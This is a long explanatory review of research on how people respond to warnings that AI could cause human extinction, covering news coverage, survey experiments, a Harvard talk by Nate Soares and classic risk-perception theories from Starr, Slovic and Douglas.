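Fiction supplies vocabulary for talking about AI. In the newspaper articles that Anthis and colleagues analysed, the cluster they labelled "dystopia" was mostly science fiction terms. One of their interviewees explained his hopes for AI through *Star Trek*, where people master the technology, and his fears through *WALL-E*, where they become its slaves. But the link between AI and science fiction in the New York Times peaked in the early 1990s, well before the growth in concern about losing control that Fast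 and Horvitz found, so that growth was probably not just due to journalists writing more about films.

Films could even make people less afraid, because someone who knows extinction by AI mainly as the plot of an action movie may treat a serious warning as entertainment. Almost everyone in Western countries knows *Terminator*, so researchers can't easily find an unexposed comparison group. They could instead randomly assign people to watch a new film and ask them about extinction weeks later, or survey people before and after a broadcast, as researchers did with the nuclear-war film *The Day After* in 1983.

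### Does coverage move opinion?

September 2026 seems like a good test case, because 69 percent of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The Straits Times reported that 55 percent in the same poll thought a slowdown would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad.

If the poll's three-point rise since August in negative views of AI's effect on society was real, and happened only among the 69% who followed the news, negative views in that group would have risen by about 4.3 points (3/0.69). That is a small change for such a large story, but the question asked about AI's effects now, so a reader newly afraid of extinction might not have changed their answer.

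Even a larger rise wouldn't show that coverage caused it. OpenAI's disclosures over the summer could have increased both coverage and concern, as could layoffs and electricity bills. Axios noted that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs and power costs. Concern can also increase coverage, because editors commission more stories about what readers already worry about. Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would have the same problem, since worried people have more reason to follow it.

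In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same people in the Netherlands repeatedly between January and October 2023 and estimated what news about ChatGPT each had read. They asked respondents how often they used each of the main newspapers and news sites, and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from those outlets. For each person, they multiplied the use of each outlet by the number and tone of its articles in the four weeks before each survey, then added up the results.

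People with more exposure to news heard about ChatGPT sooner. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, a statistical model predicted that 54 percent of people with high exposure would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of people with low exposure. But reading more negative articles did not measurably worsen people's views of ChatGPT's effect on society, and average views became slightly more positive.

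The study doesn't settle the question for extinction risk. It covered the months when the open letter and the one-sentence statement were published, but Dubèl and colleagues counted only articles that mentioned ChatGPT. Their method also relies on differences in coverage between outlets. When every outlet carries the same story, as in September 2026, everyone's exposure rises together, leaving little difference to compare.

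CARMA's figures also don't show opinion simply following coverage. Positive coverage fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in the first half of 2026, while global public trust in AI rose from 26 to 30 percent. Sanchis suggests that everyday experience with AI increasingly shapes people's opinion of it. That is plausible, but two readings a year apart can't separate the effect of experience from the effects of other changes.

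A rolling poll, which interviews a few hundred new people every day, would be more informative. If a story like Coxon's resignation breaks unexpectedly, people interviewed just before and just after should be alike in other respects, so the difference in their answers would show the combined effect of the event and its coverage. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers need some of it to vary by chance. For a 2017 study, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on agreed policy topics at randomly chosen times. Discussion of those topics on Twitter rose substantially. This is good evidence that news can direct attention, as agenda-setting theory predicts, but not that it changes beliefs about risk.

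### The dispute over company leaders' warnings

Axios reported that in September many people read Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing" from Anthropic, because the company was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. People have made similar criticisms of AI executives' warnings since 2023.

The simplest view is that the warnings are sincere. AI's leading figures have made them for years, but so have many people who don't profit from selling AI, which makes a sales campaign a less likely explanation. Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. Hubinger's figure is close to that, though his was for the next decade. Coxon gave his warning while leaving the company.

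Even a sincere warning about AI can work as an advertisement, because a product that might overpower humanity sounds worth investing in. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco companies whose executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953. Those executives responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, while AI companies, he argues, flood public debate with possible future risks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites a related argument by Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff that talk of a superintelligent takeover distracts the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that companies are already concentrating.

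Anthis and colleagues describe how a warning about AI could unintentionally help the industry. As the message "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" spreads, people drop the call for regulation, and "superintelligence is coming" excites investors. Their example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop. Sam Altman has credited him with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. The researchers present this as a plausible mechanism and don't measure its effect.

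The claim that warnings about catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present harms. Regulators might still be distracted, because they have limited staff and time.

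The warnings have had mixed results as publicity. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, Anthropic's emphasis on safety did not bring it substantially more positive coverage than its rivals in 2025, and Dario Amodei received 4 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, compared with Altman's 33 percent. Anthropic became much more visible in 2026, but Sanchis attributes this to its clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI. Investors may respond to warnings differently from journalists, but news coverage can't show whether they do.

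Others blame different groups for spreading alarm. Freethink points to the rationality and effective altruism communities, two overlapping movements concerned with clear thinking and doing the most good, and wants journalists to report on their influence. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, described a recurring "panic cycle" in which established industries feel threatened by a new technology, politicians repeat the fears and journalists seek clicks. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Kayser-Bril's, since they blame the AI industry's critics and competitors for what he considers the industry's own strategy.

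Some people who like AI also criticize the companies' warnings. An opinion piece in The Dossier, written after the November 2026 midterm elections, asked, "If AI dangers are truly grave, why do they keep building?" It argued that executives who warn of disaster while racing to sell the technology destroy public trust, and cited a July Gallup survey in which only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The survey doesn't show that the warnings caused this distrust. In the same survey, 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, which would be reason enough for many people to distrust the companies.

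Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the same warning from a chief executive who is still building AI, a researcher who has resigned, or an academic. If the complaint is right, the executive's version should lower trust in AI companies the most. The source should matter much less if people are simply taking in the information.

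## Experiments on how people respond to arguments about extinction

People who read or hear that AI could kill everyone tend to find the idea somewhat more plausible afterwards, but there is little sign that they then rank the risk above healthcare or jobs. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, where people who are already worried can't choose to be in the group that sees a warning, as they can choose to follow news about AI.

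### How bad extinction seems

How people respond to a warning about extinction depends partly on what they think extinction would destroy. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. He disagreed, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent everything later generations might have done.

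In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Parfit's thought experiment on 1,251 British participants. Participants ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and extinction. Parfit's version used 99 percent, and the lower figure was meant to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or the one between 80 percent dead and everyone dead. In the control group, which got no further information, only 23 percent chose the second.

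With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion. A person would call the second step worse only if they thought everything else lost in extinction was worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who valued humanity's future as highly as four billion lives would still choose the first step, as 77 percent did.

Schubert and colleagues randomly gave other participants altered versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows how many of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the step to 100 percent was worse.

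| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Control, plus a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity reaches a utopia unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken people's focus on human victims. More participants then treated extinction as special, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. The reminder only pointed out that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, and none if everybody died. Participants could have worked that out themselves, so many had probably not thought about it. Some may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

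The utopia version also described a much better future than people expect. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse than other participants did. An argument about the future humanity would lose may therefore do little to persuade someone who expects that future to be grim.

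By contrast, when Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause, 86 percent of those in the control group thought the final step was worse. Such people may assume that the word "extinction" carries a special weight for everyone. But if most people take it to mean a very large number of deaths, then to them the Center for AI Safety's statement, which put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, only added a third disaster to two familiar ones.

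### Large numbers and fixed priorities

People could be giving extinction low priority because of scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which reports five studies of extinction from any cause, including AI.

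They first found that how much priority people give to reducing extinction risk depends heavily on how the question is asked. Of 185 Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risks of extinction should be society's very highest priority, which is easy to agree with when the question mentions no other issues. When another 251 ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

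People's stated beliefs about how likely extinction is could explain why they rank it low. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent, and said the chance would have to be 30 percent for extinction to become the top priority. In China the medians were 15 and 40 percent. If people set priorities by comparing their estimate with this threshold, lowering the threshold should make extinction matter more to them.

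Coleman and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans. A random half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to all of humanity, while the other half answered only the question about humanity. Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for humanity from 20 to 9.5 percent.

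Even the lower threshold shows very little sensitivity to scale. Someone who weighed deaths in proportion to their number would set a threshold 8,000 times lower for eight billion people than for one million. If they put the city first only when its destruction was certain, they would put humanity first at a risk of 100/8,000 = 0.0125 percent. The median answer was 760 times as high. People don't have to weigh deaths this way, and they might also reasonably consider whether governments could do anything about the risk.

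The lower threshold also had no detectable effect on priorities. Participants rated their preference between spending on extinction prevention and on each of five current issues, from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). The average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the sample size, a true rise of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely.

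In another experiment, some of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. Most understood the lesson, with 85 percent answering at least two of three practice problems correctly. The average priority was almost the same with training (−0.69) as without it (−0.68). But training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent, perhaps because it made people more careful with probabilities.

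Without any intervention, participants on average leaned towards preventing extinction in the first experiment (0.54) and towards current issues in the second (−0.68). This gap is far larger than the effect of either intervention. People in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone, while those in the second had started by estimating how likely extinction was. The order of the questions may therefore have affected priorities more than the lesson did, though the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

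### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings about AI in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see either nothing or five headlines with short introductions on one subject, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

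Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with people who read none. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would appear to be confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and values below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

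| Judgement | Experiment (2024) | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Same | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Same | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
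| Same | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more capable of causing one, but did not consistently make people take present harms less seriously. In February they also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. That fits the Clearer Thinking study's finding that people who worry more about one problem with AI tend to worry more about the rest.

One result does suggest distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risk expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The larger June experiment found no such fall, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points was unlikely among those participants. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, so any distraction of this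 kind is probably small.

The experiments have a more basic limitation as a test of distraction. People can rate both kinds of harm as severe, but any attention, money or parliamentary time spent on one is unavailable for the other.

### Individuals and institutions

Critics of extinction warnings mostly worry that the warnings draw scarce resources away from AI's present problems. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. An online commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the headline experiments and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes made a narrower claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

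The distraction argument holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI causes now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies four effects that the argument depends on. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

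Swoboda and colleagues find the causal links weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the alarm. They also point out that academics and civil society groups signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside the executives. These replies show that critics haven't proved their case, but institutions may still have been affected. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

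The actions of governments and funders in 2023 are mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, although warnings about extinction had been in the news for months. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021.

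Funding for work on present harms evidently did not collapse. It might have grown faster without the warnings, but nobody can observe that directly. A survey experiment whose participants had no budget to divide can't show it either. Giving officials or grant-makers a fixed sum to divide, and randomly varying what they read beforehand, would test the critics' concern more directly.

### Messages meant to mobilize people

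In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. A message scores zero if people pick it as the best about as often as the worst. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It was last or second to last in most demographic groups,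 but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The result shows that existential risk was less compelling than the alternatives, but not that it was useless or put people off. Some theme has to come last in a test like this, even if all six would persuade people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction, and a single message can noticeably change a theme's average. The mental health theme would have averaged around zero without one unpopular message about an AI therapist.

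It is also uncertain whether the winning messages would mobilize anyone. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign groups and want rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They argue that campaigns about everyday harms could lead to safety tests and audits that later help against larger dangers, but acknowledge that these campaigns might get no further than measures like age limits for chatbots.

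Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. One is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people cling more tightly to their existing view of the world and dismiss the message. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could speed up in a way that feels unrealistic to anyone expecting steady improvement. The last is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

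The message test did not examine any of these explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues infer them from research on other subjects and state that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. Researchers could test the first explanation by varying whether a message mentions the reader's own death while keeping the danger the same.

The results fit some of the explanations better than others. If people avoid thinking about death, that does not easily explain why arguments about weapons of mass destruction did better than arguments about existential risk, since both threaten the reader's life. People in the focus groups also repeatedly brought up the deaths of two teenagers who had used chatbots, although someone else's death may be easier to discuss than one's own. Underestimating growth could make a takeover seem far off, but it does little to explain why people would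 dismiss a danger that arrived slowly.

The lack of a personal reference point is the most plausible of the three explanations. Parents can easily picture a child confiding in a chatbot, and most adults have worried about losing a job. But the same ranking would appear if people thought extinction was less likely than unemployment, or that a petition could do less about it. In one of the studies by Coleman and colleagues, 251 Americans rated how much various actors could do to reduce extinction risk, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.8 for governments and 3.0 for ordinary citizens.

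### An hour at Harvard

A longer argument might work better than a headline or a one-line message. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Attendees answered an anonymous survey before and after the event.

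*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of surveys taken before and after an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

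| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These averages are rough because attendees chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, and the paper counts each answer as the middle of its range. Someone whose estimate rose from 59 to 61 percent would be counted as moving 20 points. If all the rises and falls were the same size, each would be (6.4 × 89)/(29 − 6) ≈ 25 points, or slightly more than one range.

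Newcomers had not started with noticeably lower estimates than people who knew the topic well, so they did not simply have more room to move up. They also gained the most confidence in their answers. People who had heard the arguments before may have already adjusted their views. The 20 percent of experts whose estimates fell were two people, too few to show that experts found the case weak. Attendees reported their familiarity only after the event, so the talk could have changed how much they thought they had known.

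The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments. People asked the same question twice in an evening may reconsider their answer anyway, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. Soares also co-authored the paper, so he helped assess the effect of his own talk. If a similar event had more applicants than seats, the organisers could hand out tickets by lottery and also survey the people who missed out.

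The audience was also far more worried than the general public before the talk began. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If the talk impressed them less than it impressed those who answered both, the average rise overstates its effect on the whole audience.

### Size, duration and action

The headline experiments and the Harvard event moved beliefs by similar amounts relative to their scales. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability for catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a scale that spans four points, or 6 to 7 percent of the range. The Harvard average rose by 6.4 points out of 100. The questions differed, and many in the Harvard audience were already partly convinced when they arrived, so these results don't show that an hour of argument has no more effect than five headlines.

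Neither study followed up with its participants, so it is not known whether these changes lasted. The work on extinction in general and the message test had no follow-up either.

Coleman and colleagues repeated Schubert and colleagues' question about whether extinction would be bad. In their two American samples, 69 and 66 percent said it would be, compared with 78 percent of Americans in the earlier survey. The lower figures probably reflect a change in the answer options rather than in people's views. The earlier survey offered only "bad" and "not bad", while the later ones also offered "good" and "neither good nor bad", and about a quarter of respondents chose the neutral answer.

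That follow-up appeared in 2026, but its data are from 2022 to 2024. Of the studies described here, only the Harvard event took place in 2026, and it came before the summer's incidents and September's warnings. Headlines might now have less effect because most people have already seen similar ones, or more effect because the danger seems less like science fiction.

There is even less evidence on whether these arguments lead people to act. At Harvard, the share of the audience who strongly agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, but they could agree without doing anything further or choosing between issues. The message test recorded what people thought would move them to act, not whether they acted. Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring behaviour. They list signing a petition among their recorded outcomes, but the main text of their article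 gives no results for it.

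## Theories and measurements of acceptable risk

People accept a risk more readily when they have chosen it, can see its benefits and trust whoever manages it. Researchers established this mainly by studying hazards such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power, and have recently applied the same methods to AI. The results show a good deal about which uses of AI people accept. They are a weaker guide to whether people would accept a risk of extinction, because nobody has experienced extinction and individuals can't accept or refuse the risk alone.

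### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much risk society accepts by looking at what people already did. He reasoned that if millions of people drive despite the deaths on the roads, they must on balance think driving is worth it, and that death rates like these could guide decisions about new technologies. Economists call this approach revealed preferences.

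Starr estimated the death rate and the dollar benefit of a handful of activities. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk rose with about the third power of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975) reran the analysis on Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences*.

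| Starr's claim | His evidence | Otway and Cohen's result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rises with the third power of benefit | Miners' wages and accident rates | Roughly proportional, after subtracting the pay for basic work |
| Same | Voluntary activities | Power of 1.8 |
| Same | Involuntary activities | Power of about 6, from three data points |
| People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater | Gap between the two curves | The curves cross, so there is no constant gap |

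The famous factor of 1,000 is fragile because it depends on the size of the benefit. If acceptable risk rises with the sixth power of the benefit for involuntary activities and the 1.8 power for voluntary ones, each doubling of the benefit narrows the gap by a factor of about 18. A gap of 1,000 would disappear once the benefit was about five times larger. Otway and Cohen did not trust their own curves either, because moving a single point could change them a lot. They also showed that another reasonable method valued electricity at about $100 per person a year, compared with Starr's figure of about $1,000.

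They still thought choice and personal control played an important part in whether people accept a risk. But what counts as a choice is often unclear. Starr's involuntary group included motor vehicles, presumably because many people can't get to work without them. An employee whose company installs an AI assistant is in a similar position.

A more basic objection is that people may tolerate a risk without approving of it, because they don't know how large it is or can't afford a safer option. Accident statistics measure the actual risk, not what people believed it to be when they took it. Starr also pointed out that more people took up driving and flying as these became safer, but Otway and Cohen noted that American incomes had roughly quadrupled while car travel per person grew about sevenfold. People may have bought cars because they could now afford them.

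Starr attached caveats to his results, but others often repeated the numbers without them. His broader aim was to base decisions about technology on evidence. In reply to a columnist who criticised his work, he agreed that optimists should not be trusted with the future, but warned against "policies drawn from the viscera rather than from the brain".

### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues studied acceptable risk by asking people about it directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so a 20 meant twice as risky. They rated benefits in the same way, and also said how much safer each item would have to be before they found it acceptable.

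The answers supported the objection to Starr. Participants thought most of the current risks were too high, even though society tolerated them. They saw little connection between an activity's current risk and its benefits, but they would accept more risk from more beneficial activities. So Starr was probably right that people trade risk against benefit, but wrong to assume that they would choose the existing level of risk.

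Participants also rated the risks on nine characteristics, including whether people took them voluntarily, how new they were and whether they could kill many people at once. These ratings correlated so strongly that most of them could be summarised by two factors, which Slovic described in a 1987 article in *Science*. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. Unfamiliarity is high when the hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, while bicycles scored low. People most wanted governments to strictly regulate the hazards they dreaded, and unfamiliarity mattered less. That helps explain why many people find nuclear power more frightening than cars, which kill far more people.

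Extinction from AI has nearly every characteristic that should produce a high score on both factors. It would be involuntary, new and fatal to everyone, and people might not see it coming. A chatbot that drafts emails has almost none of these characteristics. AI therefore probably belongs in several places on Slovic's map, and respondents to a survey about "AI" must each decide which use or risk to think of.

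German ratings of AI scenarios support this. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) analyses the public half of a survey that the team later used to compare Germans with experts. On a scale from −100 to +100, the 1,100 respondents put the personal risk of criminals misusing AI at 68.4, the risk of AI determining warfare at 66.4 and the risk of a humorous AI at −22.5. The study compared AI scenarios only with one another, so the ratings don't show whether people dread AI more than nuclear power.

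### A single feeling about risk and benefit

Dangerous technologies that survive tend to be useful, because people abandon the ones that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people who think a technology is risky tend to think it does little good.

Slovic and his colleagues explained this with the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology from one overall good or bad feeling about it, rather than working out each separately. A correlation can't confirm this explanation, because someone could have weighed the evidence and concluded that a technology is both dangerous and useless.

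In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson published experiments on how people judge the risks and benefits of technologies. In one, participants read a short text about either the benefits or the risks of a technology such as nuclear power or food preservatives. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, though the text hadn't mentioned risk. People who read that the risk was low tended to raise their estimate of the benefit. In another experiment, the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on feeling.

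The same mechanism could make people less afraid of AI as they find it more useful. Someone who saves an hour a day with an AI assistant regularly sees its benefits, but learns nothing from them about the chance that a future system escapes control. The affect heuristic would also lead us to expect the Clearer Thinking study's finding that one general factor accounts for about half of the variation in concern about AI.

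Trends in American opinion fit less well. More people have tried AI since 2025, but concern about it ending the human race has not fallen, and conservatives have come to view everyday AI more favorably without worrying less about extinction. People seem able to separate, at least to some extent, the AI products they use from the systems they fear. No published experiment described here has told people only about AI's benefits and then asked them how likely extinction is, though such a test would be cheap to run.

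### Which uses of AI people value

Brauner and colleagues estimated how far people's ratings of a scenario's risk and benefit could predict how positive or negative they found it overall. Leaving out a small interaction term, which was not statistically significant, their result is

overall value ≈ 1.2 − 0.49 × risk + 0.67 × benefit.

People therefore valued a scenario about seven points more when they rated it ten points more useful, and about five points less when they rated it ten points riskier. The model accounted for 96.5 percent of the variation among scenarios. A scenario's perceived likelihood was not significantly related to its value.

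People often cite this to argue that benefit matters more than risk in public attitudes to AI, which is true when comparing one scenario with another. For example, people rated "AI creates valuable works of art" as fairly safe (risk −11.2) but useless (benefit −37.6), and the equation gives it a value of about −19.

But the equation also shows that risk is the main reason Germans dislike the scenarios on average. The average risk was 34.7 and the average benefit was −5.2. Compared with a scenario that is neutral on both, risk takes away 0.49 × 34.7 ≈ 17 points, and lack of benefit takes away only about 3.5. So risk is the better explanation for the public's wariness, even though a company deciding which product to launch should pay more attention to benefit.

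The equation's very high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people weigh risks against benefits to reach a verdict. Ratings of benefit and overall value had a correlation of 0.90, so many respondents may have treated "useful" and "positive" as nearly the same question. If both answers come from a general feeling about each scenario, the equation describes that feeling well.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured the acceptability of 100 possible ways to use or treat AI in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. Half were personal and half involved organisations. Each of the 589 Americans in the final sample saw 12 drawn at random from one half. They ticked whether each one was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The scores ranged from 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant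 to 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

Together, the five qualities predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability across 100 uses of AI. To avoid overstating the model's accuracy, the researchers predicted each use from a model fitted to the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 percent. People apparently object to some uses of AI for reasons that more safety or more benefit would not remove, such as believing that a use is dishonest.

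Participants may still have disliked a use first and ticked the bad qualities afterwards. Eriksson and colleagues therefore averaged the ticks of people who found a use acceptable and people who did not, giving both groups equal weight. The five qualities then predicted 46.6 percent, much less than before, but this still suggests that opponents and supporters partly agree on what a use of AI is like.

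The weight of each quality depended on who was using the AI. Each number in the table is the predicted change in acceptability if everyone ticked the quality, compared with no one ticking it.

| Quality | Personal uses | Uses by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial to someone | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
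| Reduces accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 |

The numbers are rough, with only 40 uses in each column, but they fit Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk. Personal benefit seems to count most when people decide for themselves whether to use AI. When a court or an employer decides for them, people give less weight to benefit "to someone" and want to know who will answer for mistakes.

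### Trust in the people in charge

Hardly anyone can check whether an AI company has made its systems safe, so people have to judge the company instead. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk mainly for hazards that people knew little about. This suggests that trust should matter a great deal for advanced AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Only 3 percent had a lot.

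Low trust has not made AI use collapse, so trust evidently matters more for whether people want independent oversight of a technology than for whether they use it. In the same poll, 86 percent wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People can use a product whose makers they distrust and still want someone else to inspect it, as most do with food.

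Research on trust in AI is extensive, but the term is loosely defined. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. On average, each study used the word "trust" more than 100 times, but only about a tenth of them focused on it. Trust can mean confidence that a system works, or faith in the company that built it or the hospital that bought it, so results about one kind don't necessarily apply to the others.

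Distrust can make AI more attractive. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) distinguish people who welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it from people who welcome it as a replacement for officials or editors they consider biased. They analysed provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 national samples of the World Values Survey, which asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The survey couldn't distinguish between these motives. But the role of trust varied by country and depended on who was being trusted, while general optimism about science and technology was among the leading predictors of a favourable view in every country.

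It is also unclear whether distrust causes fear of AI, because people who already dislike AI have a reason to distrust those who sell it. Polls that measure trust and fear at the same time can't show which causes the other. It would help to test whether a real change in oversight, such as a law requiring outside inspections, reduces fear among people who learn of it.

### Worldviews and the choice of dangers

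The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a different explanation in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that every society faces more dangers than it can worry about, and that people focus on the ones that support their view of how society should work. Egalitarians, who distrust hierarchy and large companies, stress the dangers of industrial technology because those dangers discredit the people who profit from it. Individualists play down the same dangers because taking them seriously would justify regulation. Hierarchists accept risks that recognised experts have approved. Fatalists see little point in worrying about what they can't control.

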